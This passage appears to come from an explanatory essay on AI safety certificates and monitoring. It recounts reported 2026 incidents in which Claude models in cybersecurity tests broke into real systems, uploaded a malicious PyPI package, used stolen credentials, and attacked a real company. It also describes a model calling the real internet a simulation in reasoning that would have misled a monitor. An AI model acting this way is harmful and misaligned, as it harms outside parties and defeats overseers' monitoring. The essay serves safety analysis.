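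Withdrawing a certificate is only useful if the system can run without the AI. A company can switch off a chatbot, but a national grid or an aircraft in flight has to keep running. If an AI controller has run a grid for five years, the human operators may also be out of practice when the certificate ends, which would probably happen during a storm. They would need to take control regularly in calm weather to keep their skills.

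### A false assumption that lasted for months

Some cybersecurity tests in 2026 show how an assumption about the environment can fail unnoticed. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models had broken into real systems in four incidents. In each test, the model was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The earliest incident was in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

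Nobody had issued a formal certificate for these tests. A proof that the tests couldn't harm outsiders would probably have assumed that the test environment was sealed, so its conclusion could have been false even if every step was valid. ARIA's call for proposals excludes this kind of mistake, a wrongly configured system, from the attacks that its proofs are meant to stop.

The models encountered plenty of evidence that the internet was real, but one of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly called it a simulation in its written reasoning and continued the task. In July, Anthropic mostly accepted that such statements reflected the models' beliefs. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on this misleading reasoning. A check on an assumption should therefore use evidence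 that the AI system hasn't already interpreted. Here, an automatic attempt to reach an outside website before each test would have revealed the open connection.

The incidents also weaken the argument that a dangerous AI must have an accurate world model. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, because it wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise.

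### What monitoring can't undo

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. Removing the package couldn't undo the earlier installations.

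Monitoring prevents harm only if a warning comes early enough and people can still do something about it. Both conditions may fail for the plastic-eating microbe. Suppose 1,000 cells escape from the treatment site, their number doubles every day, and instruments can't detect them until there are a trillion. The first warning would come after 30 days. Switching off the AI system that proposed the release would not stop the microbes from multiplying.

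The black-box simplex design would block the release, even as a small trial, because no backup could retrieve the microbes. Developers who wanted to allow it would have to exempt it from the rule that the system must always be able to recover. The certificate would then depend entirely on evidence gathered before the release.
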